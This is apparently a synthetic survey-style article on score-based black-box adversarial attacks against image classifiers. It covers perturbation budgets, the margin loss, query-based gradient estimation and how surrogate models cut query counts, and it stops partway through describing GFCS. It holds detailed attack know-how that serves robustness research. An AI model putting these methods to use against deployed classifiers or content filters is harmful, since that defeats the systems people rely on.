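# Score-based black-box adversarial attacks that combine surrogate models with query feedback

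## What a score-based black-box attack is and how its success is measured

A score-based black-box attack slightly changes a machine-learning classifier's input to make it err, when the attacker can see only the scores the classifier returns. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and a score is the number, often a probability, that it gives to a class. The attacker submits an altered input, reads the scores, alters the input again, and repeats this until the highest score belongs to a wrong class. Some attackers also use a surrogate, a second model to which they have full access. Attacks that combine a surrogate with the scores need far fewer queries to the classifier than attacks that use the scores alone. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, especially those trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

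*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart.

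Goodfellow and colleagues took the direction of each tiny step from the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the classifier's error grows as that value rises. To explain why this works, they consider a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score adds ε·m·n to it, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same. A colour image 299 pixels square has 268,203 values, so with weights of size 0.001 and steps of 1/255, the score moves by about 1.05. If the directions are chosen at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.002. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the explanation to hold. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the direction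 of the changes, which a black-box attacker cannot look up.

### How large a change counts as small

Researchers set a perturbation budget in advance, which is the largest change to the input they allow, measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits the total change, and the attacker can choose how to distribute it across the pixels.

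Attacks on ImageNet models often use an L2 budget of √(0.001·D), where D is the number of pixel values in the image and each value lies between 0 and 1. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) keeps it and calls it the common choice. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, D is 268,203 and the bound is about 16.4.

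Spread evenly over the image, a bound of 16.4 allows a root-mean-square change of √0.001, or 0.032, per pixel value, which is about 8 steps on the usual scale of 255. This figure doesn't depend on D, so it also holds for smaller images, although the bound itself drops to 12.3 at 224 by 224 pixels. With the bound of 16.4, the attacker can instead push one pixel value in every thousand (268 in total) all the way from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 rules that out but still permits a change of 8/255 to every value at once.

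Researchers tend to assume that changes of this size escape notice. The usual L2 budget allows about five times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues reported when they had full access to their classifier and looked for the smallest change that would work. Their average root-mean-square distortion was 0.0065 over 64 images on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network.

### What the attacker can see

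With full access to a model's parameters, an attacker can compute the gradient exactly. This is the white-box setting. In the black-box setting the attacker learns about the target model, the classifier under attack, only through queries, each of which consists of one input sent and the answer returned. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorted the answers by how much they contain:

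- the scores of all classes;
- the scores of the few highest classes only (the "top-k" setting);
- the winning label and no score at all (the "hard-label" setting).

Score-based attacks need some form of score from the target model. Most of the literature assumes that the attacker sees all of the model's scores, but many real services return fewer.

An early experiment shows how much an attacker loses as the model's answers contain less information. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, without a surrogate. Each attack targeted a particular wrong class and was allowed an L-infinity change of at most 0.05.

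| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

These figures are old, and they reflect the quality of attacks in 2018 as much as how useful the information is. Attackers do not always make good use of the information they have. When Suya and colleagues later compared attacks that received only the top score, a newer method that used only the label mostly outperformed them.

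### The margin loss, with an example

To use scores, the attacker needs to boil them down to one number that measures progress. The usual choice is the margin loss, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define as follows:

margin loss = score of the true class − highest score among the other classes

The margin loss is positive while the classifier is right. It turns negative when another class scores higher than the true one, which means the attack has succeeded. Some papers, including that of Lord and colleagues, reverse the sign and try to increase the number instead. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the loop that many score-based attacks share. The attacker proposes a change within the perturbation budget, queries the target model, and keeps the change only if the margin loss fell. This repeats until the loss turns negative or the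 queries run out.

Here is the loop on an invented classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat.

| Query | Image sent | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss | The attacker then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | starts from here |
| 2 | Original with change A | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.24 | keeps A |
| 3 | Original with A and B | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.32 | discards B |
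| 4 | Original with A and C | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.42 | −0.01 | stops, having succeeded |

Query 2 lowered the margin loss from 0.30 to 0.24 without changing the label, so the attacker knows from that one answer that A helped. An attacker who saw only labels would have seen "cat" three times and then "fox", with no sign before the last answer that any change was working. The attacker can also learn from the failed change B. A classifier responds almost linearly to a small enough step, so if adding B raised the loss, subtracting it will probably lower it. Lord and colleagues' attack therefore tries adding each direction and, if that fails, subtracts it.

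The attack in the table is untargeted, so it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong class. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, defines the corresponding loss as the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class. If the target were "dog", the loss would be 0.55 − 0.31 = 0.24 at query 2 and 0.42 − 0.17 = 0.25 at query 4. The change that completed the untargeted attack raises this loss slightly, so the attacker would discard it. Targeted attacks are harder for this reason, and their results should not be listed in the same column as untargeted ones.

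### Surrogates and transfer

The loop above does not specify where the changes A, B and C come from. If the attacker picks them at random, most will do almost nothing, as the coin-toss arithmetic suggests. A surrogate supplies better candidates. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) require only that the surrogate solve the same classification problem as the target model and that the attacker know its parameters. Today it is often a pretrained network that anyone can download. In early work, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained their own in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using the target model's answers as labels. Either way, the attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient exactly and hope that it points in roughly the direction that would also work against the target model.

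Attacks that use surrogate models rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer from the start and were surprised that it occurred even between networks trained on separate sets of images. They built six small models for recognising handwritten digits, made adversarial examples that always fooled the model they were made for, and tested them on the other five. Error rates on those five ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models.

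Black-box attacks differ in which of these resources they use. A transfer attack creates the adversarial image using only surrogates, then sends it to the target model. It needs no queries beforehand, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, it cannot correct itself when following the surrogate's gradient fails to fool the target. A query-only attack uses the target model's scores and no surrogate. It can correct itself at every step, but it needs many queries because it has to search for a good direction in a space of about 270,000 dimensions.

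A combined attack, which many papers call a "hybrid" attack, takes candidate changes from a surrogate and checks them against the target model's scores. Suya and colleagues find two main ways of doing this. In the first, the surrogate gives the search a better starting image or better directions to try. In the second, the attacker uses the target model's answers to train the surrogate further, or to adjust how much weight each of several surrogates receives, so that the resulting examples transfer better.

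### Success rates and query counts

The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both the perturbation budget and a query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines the query budget as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack on that input counts as a failure. Cheng and colleagues and Lord and colleagues both set it at 10,000. Queries can be slow and expensive. At the prices that Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018 for one commercial image filter, a million queries cost about $2,400. It makes sense to attack only images that the target model classifies correctly, since an image it already gets wrong needs no attack. Lord and colleagues used 2,000 such photographs.

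Two attacks with the same success rate can need very different numbers of queries, so papers also report the mean or median number used. Cheng and colleagues take the mean over successful attacks only. The median is the middle count in sorted order. Suppose an attack succeeds on five images after 4, 5, 6, 9 and 4,000 queries. The median is 6 and the mean is about 805. The median is a guide to how many queries an attacker should expect to use on an ordinary image, while the mean is the average per image over many images, including the difficult ones.

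Real query counts have this lopsided shape. Lord and colleagues don't report means because they consider the mean a poor summary of such a long-tailed distribution. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the combined attack P-RGF, reported a mean of 745 queries against Inception-v3 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Lord and colleagues ran their own version of P-RGF against the same type of network, with the same type of surrogate and the same perturbation budget, and reported a median of 282. The images and code differed, so the comparison is loose, but a reader who compared the two figures could easily mistake what is partly a change of statistic for a better attack.

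Combined attacks look strong by any of these measures. Using ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, Lord and colleagues fooled VGG-16, another standard ImageNet classifier, on 99.9% of images with a median of 6 queries. This result could reflect how effective the search is, how much the two budgets allow, or how closely the surrogate resembles the target model, since both learned the same task from the same public photographs. Lord and colleagues lean towards the last explanation, and present their low query counts as evidence that the networks are very similar.

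It is also unclear how far such results carry over to defended systems. VGG-16 had no defence. When Cheng and colleagues tested their strongest version of P-RGF on an Inception-v3 that compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, a mild defence, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 81.1% and the mean number of queries rose from 649 to 2,120. Lord and colleagues call it "controversial" whether an attacker would have both scores and a usable surrogate in practice, and they take no side. If real targets are better defended than the test models, or return less score information, then success rates near 100% overstate the practical threat.

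## Theory: the cost of estimating a gradient and what a surrogate saves

An attacker who cannot access the target model's gradient can still estimate it through queries. Querying the model on a slightly altered image shows how much the loss changes in the direction of the alteration, and enough of these measurements give an estimate of the gradient. Mathematicians call this zeroth-order optimisation because it uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. The theory gives the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient and how many of them a surrogate can replace.

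### Measuring a gradient with queries

Let x be the current image and f(x) the loss that the attacker computes from the target model's scores. To find out how the loss responds to pixel value i, the attacker raises that value by a small amount σ and queries, lowers it by σ and queries again, and divides the difference by the distance between the two images:

slope along pixel value i ≈ [f(x + σeᵢ) − f(x − σeᵢ)] / 2σ

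Here eᵢ is the change that affects value i alone. ZOO (for "zeroth-order optimisation"), an attack from 2017, estimates the gradient this way. Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of queries it needs is proportional to D, the number of pixel values. At two queries per value, one complete gradient for an image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries, and the gradient changes whenever the attacker changes the image. Lord and colleagues list ways ZOO's designers proposed to reduce the number of queries, including adjusting coordinates one at a time without waiting for a full gradient, and working from coarse changes to fine ones.

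The attacker doesn't have to probe one pixel value at a time. RGF, the random gradient-free method, changes all of them at once along a random direction u of length 1:

estimate from one direction = ([f(x + σu) − f(x)] / σ) · u

The fraction is the slope along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector that is longer where the slope is steeper and points opposite to u where the slope is negative. The attacker averages the estimates from q directions, each of which takes one query because f(x) is already known. NES (natural evolution strategies), which Ilyas and colleagues used for their 2018 results, is similar, but it draws directions from a normal distribution and queries both x + σu and x − σu.

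The probing steps have to be short because the loss is curved, and a long step measures the curvature along with the slope. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) bounds the error at Lσ/2, where σ is the step length and L limits how fast the gradient can change between images. In the P-RGF experiments, σ was 0.0001·√D, or about 0.05 for Inception-v3, compared with a perturbation budget of 16.4.

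Suppose an image has three pixel values, the true gradient is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and the attacker probes three mutually perpendicular directions. The gradient alignment of a direction is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. For a direction of length 1, the alignment is the measured slope divided by the gradient's length.

| Direction probed | Slope | Alignment | Alignment squared |
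|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 4/9 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | 4/9 |
| (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1 | −0.33 | 1/9 |

After two probes, the attacker adds 2·(0.8, 0.6, 0) and 2·(0, 0, 1) to get the estimate (1.6, 1.2, 2). This estimate's alignment with the true gradient is about 0.94, and the squared alignment, 8/9, is the sum of the first two entries in the last column. With the third probe, the attacker recovers the true gradient, (1, 2, 2), exactly.

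### What q random directions are worth

The squares in the last column add up to 1. By Pythagoras' theorem they do so for any complete set of perpendicular directions. With D pixel values a complete set has D members, and if the attacker picks them at random, no member is favoured over another. Each therefore has an expected squared alignment of 1/D, and q of them together have

expected squared alignment = q / D

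Cheng, Wu and Zhu also prove that the sum in the example, which is the projection of the gradient onto the probed directions, is the direction best aligned with the gradient that an attacker can construct from those q slopes. RGF's simple average does nearly as well because random directions in a space this large are already almost perpendicular.

For D = 268,203 and q = 50, the expected squared alignment is 0.000186, so 50 queries should give an alignment of about 0.014. Reaching 0.5 would take about 67,000 queries. Using more directions per step does not reduce the total number of queries, because doubling q doubles both the squared alignment and the queries used in each step. Better estimators are also unlikely to help much. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier work had shown that existing methods are already close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient.

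Query-only attacks nevertheless usually succeed within a couple of thousand queries, in good part because the perturbation budget is generous. Suppose the loss is linear and a change along the exact gradient would fool the target model after using a fraction r of the L2 budget. A change that uses the whole budget then needs an alignment of only r with the gradient, which takes about r²D random directions. That is about 670 queries if r is 1/20 and about 10,700 if r is 1/5, which is more than the usual query budget. Halving the perturbation budget doubles r and so quadruples the number of queries. Real classifiers are not linear, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a low query count depends heavily on how large a change the experimenter allowed.

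### Query-only methods that spend less

Several query-only attacks improve on plain estimation by exploiting regularities in images or by not estimating the gradient at all. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes two regularities that the Bandits attack exploits. The gradient at one step resembles the gradient at the step before, so the attacker starts from the previous estimate. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can probe coarse patterns and ignore fine detail. The survey reports that Bandits uses 1,117 queries on average, compared with about 1,735 for NES.

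The formula shows when coarse patterns improve the gradient estimate. Cheng and colleagues borrowed the idea for a version of their own attack, drawing random directions on a grid of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours and enlarging them to full size. The search then has 7,500 dimensions. If the coarse patterns contain a share s of the gradient's squared length, q directions have an expected squared alignment of about s·q/7,500. This is higher than the full-space value of q/268,203 when s exceeds 2.8%. If s were a fifth, 50 queries would give an alignment, before squaring, of 0.036, compared with 0.014 for directions drawn from the full space.

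SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) does not estimate the gradient. It runs the keep-or-discard loop from the cat example, adding or subtracting directions drawn at random from a fixed perpendicular set, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*. Every query is both a measurement and a possible step. SimBA uses only the sign of each slope, so it takes steps of the same length in steep and shallow directions. On a linear loss with no favoured directions, equal steps with the right signs still reach √(2/π), or about 80%, of the alignment that exact slopes would give. Yang and colleagues note that SimBA outperformed several more complex attacks, including Bandits.

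Square Attack also works by trial and error, but each change it tries is a square patch at a random position in the image. A patch changes neighbouring pixels together, so the method probably benefits from the same regularity that Bandits uses. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) considered it the best query-only attack of its time in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They also show how all these methods are related. Each computes f(x + μu) − f(x), the change in loss after a trial step of size μ along u. An estimating attack multiplies u by this change, whereas a searching attack only checks whether it is negative.

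### Adding one direction from a surrogate

Now suppose the attacker has a surrogate and computes its gradient at the current image. Call the alignment of this direction with the target model's gradient a. One query along it captures a² of the gradient's squared length. The remaining 1 − a² lies in the D − 1 dimensions perpendicular to the surrogate's direction, and q random directions in that space capture a share q/(D − 1) of it on average. Therefore

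expected squared alignment = a² + (1 − a²) · q / (D − 1)

If we assume a = 0.1, the surrogate's gradient is about 84 degrees from the true one, which is nearly perpendicular. The table shows how much a surrogate this weakly aligned helps for an image with 268,203 pixel values.

| Directions queried | Queries | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 50 | 0.014 |
| Surrogate only | 1 | 0.100 |
| Surrogate and 50 random | 51 | 0.101 |
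| 2,682 random | 2,682 | 0.100 |

A single surrogate direction replaces about 2,700 random ones, and adding 50 random directions to it leaves the gradient estimate almost unchanged. The number replaced is a²D, where a is the surrogate direction's alignment with the true gradient and D is the number of input dimensions, so the same alignment replaces more random directions on larger images.

How much this shortens the whole attack depends on the perturbation budget. In the linear case above, with a loose budget (r = 1/20), an alignment of 0.1 is more than enough, and one query replaces 670. With a tighter budget (r = 1/5), the surrogate's direction cannot succeed by itself, and the attacker still needs about 8,100 random directions, about a quarter fewer than the 10,700 needed without the surrogate. Combined attacks can do better on real networks, where the gradient changes during the attack,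 because recomputing the surrogate's gradient at each new image gives the attacker new information.

A second surrogate helps only if its direction differs from the first one's. Two surrogate directions with an alignment of 0.1 each give 0.141 together if they are perpendicular, 0.115 if the cosine between them is 0.5, and 0.1 if they coincide. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) derives the expected alignment with several surrogates for attacks that receive only labels. It also points out that random directions all have roughly the same alignment, so the sign of the slope along each is enough, whereas surrogate directions differ in quality, so their slopes need to be measured more precisely.

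### How well surrogates align in practice

The value of 0.1 is the right order of magnitude, at least on small images. In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) attacked a WRN-28, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They recorded the average alignment during the attack for each of eight surrogates. In untargeted attacks it ranged from 0.108 for a ResNet-110 to 0.235 for a large ResNeXt-101. In targeted attacks it was lower with every surrogate, between 0.085 and 0.189. With a random vector in place of the surrogate's gradient, the alignment was 0.026 in untargeted attacks and 0.022 in targeted ones, a little above the 0.018 that the formula gives for one random direction in 3,072 dimensions.

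By the a²D rule, each of these surrogates was as useful as 36 to 170 random directions in the untargeted attacks. With the same alignments on an image of 299 by 299 pixels, each would be as useful as roughly 3,100 to 14,800. Measurements on CIFAR-10 cannot show whether alignment holds up at that size.

Attacks tend to need fewer queries when the surrogate is better aligned, as Ma and colleagues conclude, but the relationship is loose. Attacks using a DenseNet-100 with an alignment of 0.221 averaged 116 queries, more than the 98 needed with a VGG-19 that had half that alignment. The lowest average, 48 queries, came from a DenseNet-190 that ranked only fourth by alignment.

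### How P-RGF weights the surrogate

An attacker with a surrogate still has to decide how far to trust it. P-RGF, or prior-guided RGF, answers this by tilting RGF's random directions towards the surrogate's gradient v, scaled to length 1. Each probe is

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

where w is a random direction perpendicular to v, and λ sets the tilt. At λ = 1/D the probes are as good as untilted, and at λ = 1 they all coincide with the surrogate's gradient. Cheng and colleagues derive the λ that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, after scaling it to the best length:

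| Squared alignment of the surrogate | Best λ |
|---|---|
| a² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2) | 0 |
| in between | (1 − a²)(a²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2a²Dq − a⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) |
| a² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2) | 1 |

With D = 268,203 and the 50 directions per estimate that they used, the two thresholds correspond to alignments of 0.0019 and 0.019. The range between them is narrow. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 is far above both, so the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged and saves all 50 queries. At an alignment of 0.01, the best λ is 0.013, and the estimate reaches an alignment of 0.0146, barely better than the 0.0137 from random directions alone. Most of the saving in P-RGF must therefore come from steps where the attacker skips the random probes.

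The rule requires the attacker to know a, which is the slope along v divided by the length of the target model's gradient. One query gives the slope. The attacker estimates the length by probing a few random directions. The squared slope along a random direction equals, on average, the squared length divided by D, so the attacker multiplies the mean squared slope by D and takes the square root. Cheng and colleagues used ten probes and repeated them only every tenth step, because the length changes slowly. Ten probes leave a typical error of about 22%, which matters little when the alignment is several times the threshold.

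An adaptive λ clearly beat a fixed one. Against Inception-v3, fixing λ at 0.5 raised the mean from 745 queries to 1,119. The exact form of the rule seems to matter less. Cheng and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the surrogate's gradient and an ordinary RGF estimate, again dropping the random probes when the surrogate was good enough. This method needed a mean of 735 queries.

The 2021 analysis uses a simpler estimator without λ. The attacker uses one query for the surrogate's direction and q queries for random directions perpendicular to it, then weights each direction by its measured slope, as in the three-pixel example. This is the projection to which the a² formula applies. When the surrogate's alignment is 0.01 and q is 50, the estimate's alignment is 0.017, so this estimator uses a weak surrogate better than P-RGF does. With a strong surrogate, it wastes the 50 random queries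 unless the attacker skips them, as P-RGF does.

### From alignment to convergence

Alignment describes a single estimate, and an attack consists of many steps. Cheng, Wu and Zhu connect the two. In their procedure, each step follows the estimated direction for a distance proportional to the slope along it. If C is the expected squared alignment, a step lowers the loss on average by at least

C · (length of the gradient)² / 2L′

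where L′ depends on the smoothness of the loss and on the step size. Guaranteed progress per step is thus proportional to the squared alignment.

For a smooth, convex loss, which has a single valley and no false bottoms, the remaining distance to the minimum value after T steps is on average at most

2L′R² / (C(T + 1))

Here C must be a lower bound that holds at every step, and R is the greatest distance from the minimum at which the loss is no higher than at the start. The bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore proportional to 1/C. With 50 random directions per step, 1/C is about 5,400. Adding a surrogate whose alignment stays at 0.1 reduces it to about 98, which lowers the bound by a factor of about 55 for one extra query per step. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least some fixed τ, the remaining distance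 shrinks exponentially, at a rate of τC/L′ per step.

A bad surrogate wastes one query per step but does no other harm. Setting a to zero in the formula leaves q/(D − 1), which is no smaller than the q/D obtained without a surrogate, so the convergence guarantee is at least as good.

Classifier losses are not convex, so only some of the theorems' guarantees apply to attacks. The guarantee for a single step still holds because its proof needs only smoothness, but the guarantee of ending up near the lowest point no longer does. Qin and colleagues drop convexity and assume only that the loss cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows with the cube of D, and it guarantees only a nearly flat point on a smoothed version of the loss. For an ImageNet image, D³ is about 2 × 10¹⁶, so this bound is too large to be informative about attacks that finish in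 hundreds of queries. The convex theorems also assume exact slopes and unlimited movement, whereas a real attacker works with finite differences inside a perturbation budget.

A more serious gap for combined attacks is that the theorems quantify the benefit of a given alignment but give no reason to expect any alignment from a surrogate. Cheng, Wu and Zhu call bounding the alignment "usually challenging" and leave it for later work. The case for surrogates therefore depends on measurements like those on CIFAR-10.

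They can bound the alignment for one other source of directions, the attacker's own previous estimate, which Bandits also uses. If steps are short, the gradient changes little between them and the old estimate stays useful. In theory, this should make an attack less sensitive to a badly chosen step size. In targeted attacks on 500 images of handwritten digits, halving the step size roughly doubled the median number of queries for plain RGF, from 777 to 1,596. With the previous estimate included, the median rose only from 484 to 572. An accelerated variant, which has a better guarantee in the convex case, did almost no better, with medians of 484 and 550 at the same two step sizes.

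### Directions that merely help

Many successful attacks don't try to estimate the gradient, and for them the theory asks for more than is necessary. A greedy attacker, one who keeps any step that improves the loss, needs only a direction that leads downhill. The smoothness bound that underlies the convergence theorems gives the condition. A step of length η along a direction with alignment a is sure to lower the loss if

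η < 2a · (length of the gradient) / L

A surrogate's gradient can be poorly aligned with the target model's and still be good enough if the step is short or the target's gradient is large. The attack of Lord and colleagues relies on this when it takes fixed-length steps along a surrogate's gradient without estimating the size of the target's gradient.

The same condition explains why a greedy attack can stall. Ma and colleagues followed the surrogate's gradient and switched to the opposite direction whenever the loss moved the wrong way. This happened in 56% to 62% of all steps in untargeted L2 attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks. If the loss were linear, the opposite direction would always have helped in those cases, but it helped in only 60% to 69% of them. Curvature therefore often outweighed the slope in both directions at the step length they used, a tenth of the perturbation budget. Most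 of the steps counted come from long attacks on images that were hard to attack, so the surrogate's gradient was probably more reliable on an ordinary image.

Alignment also varies during an attack and between images, which a formula with a single value of a does not capture. Cheng and colleagues tracked alignment during attacks on Inception-v3 and found that the surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start and became less useful with each iteration. To see the effect of variation between images, suppose a surrogate has an alignment of 0.2 on half the images and 0 on the other half. The average is 0.1, but half the attacks end almost at once and the others need as many queries as a query-only attack. The reported query counts for combined attacks have a similar long tail.

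For the difficult images, where the surrogate's main gradient fails, the attacker needs other directions to try. Each of the surrogate's 1,000 class scores has its own gradient, and Lord and colleagues draw random mixtures of these. This cuts the search from 268,203 dimensions to 1,000. By the same arithmetic as for coarse patterns, a random direction from this smaller space is better than one from the full space if the smaller space contains more than 0.4% of the squared length of the target model's gradient.

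## How attacks combine a surrogate with queries

A surrogate can supply a starting image for the search, directions to search in, or a family of candidate images that the attacker chooses from using queries. Some attackers also retrain the surrogate as the target model returns scores. These choices affect what the attacker needs before the first query and what happens when the surrogate is a poor match for the target model.

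### A starting point

The simplest combination is to attack the surrogate first and fall back on a query-only search wherever the result doesn't transfer. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, built such an attack from existing parts:

1. The attacker runs a white-box attack on several surrogates at once. It takes 100 short steps along the gradient of their summed losses and pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step leaves it. This procedure is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD.
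2. The attacker sends the result to the target model. If the model errs, the attack has cost one query.
3. If not, the attacker starts a query-only attack, such as NES, from the failed image instead of the original. The perturbation budget still limits the distance from the original.

The third step relies on the idea that models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between classes, so an image that fools the surrogates should at least lie closer to the target model's boundary than the original does. Experiments mostly support this. In targeted attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier, the original was the better starting point for at most 28 images in 1,000. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the targeted examples transferred, but starting from the ones that failed still cut the average number of queries NES needed on those images by about a fifth.

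The attacker needs only trained surrogates for the same task and can follow them with any query-only search. Hybrid-Square, for example, starts Square Attack from the surrogate's adversarial image when that image fails to fool the target. The weakness of this approach is that it uses the surrogate only once. If the surrogate's adversarial examples exploit features that the target model ignores, the attack needs as many queries as a query-only search. Suya and colleagues found that the surrogate's starting points helped little when they used ordinary surrogates to attack adversarially trained models.

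An attacker who has many images and needs only some of them to succeed can rank the images before sending any query, starting with those that fooled the most surrogates in the fewest PGD steps. After one query per image, the attacker can rank the images that failed more accurately by the target model's loss. In an experiment where the attacker wanted ten successes from a pool of 100 ImageNet images, prioritising saved over 70% of the queries compared with random order. An average query count over all images therefore overstates how many queries an attacker needs when free to choose which images to attack.

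### Search directions

Suya and colleagues also considered using the surrogates' gradients throughout the search, but dropped the idea because these gradients were almost perpendicular to the target model's. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, however, an almost perpendicular direction can still replace thousands of random ones. P-RGF, Subspace Attack, SWITCH, output-diversified sampling and GFCS all exploit the small overlap between the gradients, but use their queries differently.

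**Subspace Attack.** Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, began by testing how many dimensions an attack needs. They confined the Bandits attack to a random subspace of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values. With 2,000 random dimensions it failed about as often as it did in the full space. A smaller space can therefore be enough, and the gradients of a few surrogates should span a better one than random directions do. Their attack keeps a running estimate g of the target model's gradient and repeats four steps:

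1. Pick one surrogate at random and compute its gradient u at the current image.
2. Form two variants of the estimate, g + τu and g − τu, where τ is a small constant. Shift the image slightly along each and query both.
3. Add a multiple of u to g, in proportion to the difference between the two losses.
4. Move the image a fixed step along the sign of g and clip it to the perturbation budget.

Each round uses two queries, and the attack updates the image whether or not the loss has improved. Using one surrogate per round saves computation, and query counts barely changed when Yan and colleagues computed all five surrogate gradients in every round instead.

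The estimate g is always a sum of surrogate gradients, so the attack works poorly if the target model's gradient lies mostly outside the space they span. Yan and colleagues widen this space with dropout, which switches off a random part of the surrogate each time and so changes its gradient slightly. The share switched off starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per round to 50%. With surrogates trained on 2,000 images, dropout reduced the failure rate against a wide residual network from 9.6% to 0.3%. It helped less with surrogates trained on the target model's own 50,000 images, where the failure rate fell from 1.4% to 0.2% but the mean number of queries rose from 59 to 111.

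These experiments also show that an attacker may need little data. The 2,000 images came from a separate dataset with the same ten classes, and none had been used to train the target model. For ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained their surrogates on 75,000 separate images, a small fraction of the size of the usual training set.

SWITCH, by Ma and colleagues, tries a step along the surrogate's gradient instead of estimating the target model's gradient. It uses one query to check the step and accepts it if the loss moves the right way. Otherwise it queries the opposite step. If both steps move the loss the wrong way, SWITCH takes the less harmful one, because the surrogate's gradient would be the same at an unchanged image and the attack would repeat the same two failures.

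When both signs fail, a variant called SWITCH-RGF uses about 50 queries to estimate the target model's gradient from random directions, then follows that estimate. This moves the image to a place where the surrogate may be useful again. SWITCH-RGF can approach the success rate of a query-only attack while using random directions only at the steps where the surrogate fails. Plain SWITCH needs fewer queries but can move the image without making progress, since nothing ensures that its loss improves.

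**Output-diversified sampling.** A surrogate has more than one gradient to offer. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, start from the observation that a random change to the pixels hardly changes a network's scores, so most random probes tell the attacker little. They look for changes that move the scores in random ways instead. The attacker draws one weight wₖ for each class, uniformly between −1 and 1, and computes

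direction = gradient of (w₁ · score₁ + w₂ · score₂ + … ), scaled to length 1

where the scores are the surrogate's. A new draw of weights gives a new direction. In SimBA-ODS, these directions replace the fixed set that SimBA normally uses. The attacker picks a surrogate at random, draws a direction, tries adding it and then subtracting it, and keeps whichever improves the target model's loss.

Tashiro and colleagues checked that the variety carries over between models. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, directions drawn in this way spread the target's outputs about ten times as far apart as Gaussian noise did. Surrogates with random weights gave no such advantage, but surrogates trained on images from outside the target model's distribution still helped. The attack therefore needs a surrogate that has learned visual features, which can come from somewhat different data.

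Each direction SimBA-ODS tries is a random mixture of the gradients of the surrogate's class scores that gives the class the attacker wants to suppress no special weight over the other 999. It never tries the most obvious direction, the gradient of the loss.

**GFCS.** Lord and colleagues put the obvious direction first and keep the random mixtures in reserve. The name stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". In an untargeted attack, GFCS works as follows:

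1. From the target model's latest scores, note the leading class and the runner-up.
2. Pick a surrogate that the attack has not yet tried at this image. Compute the gradient of the runner-up's score minus the leader's score on that surrogate, and scale it to length 1.
3. Take a step of fixed length along this direction, project the result back into the L2 budget, and query. Keep the step if the same difference has risen on the target model. If it hasn't, try the opposite step.
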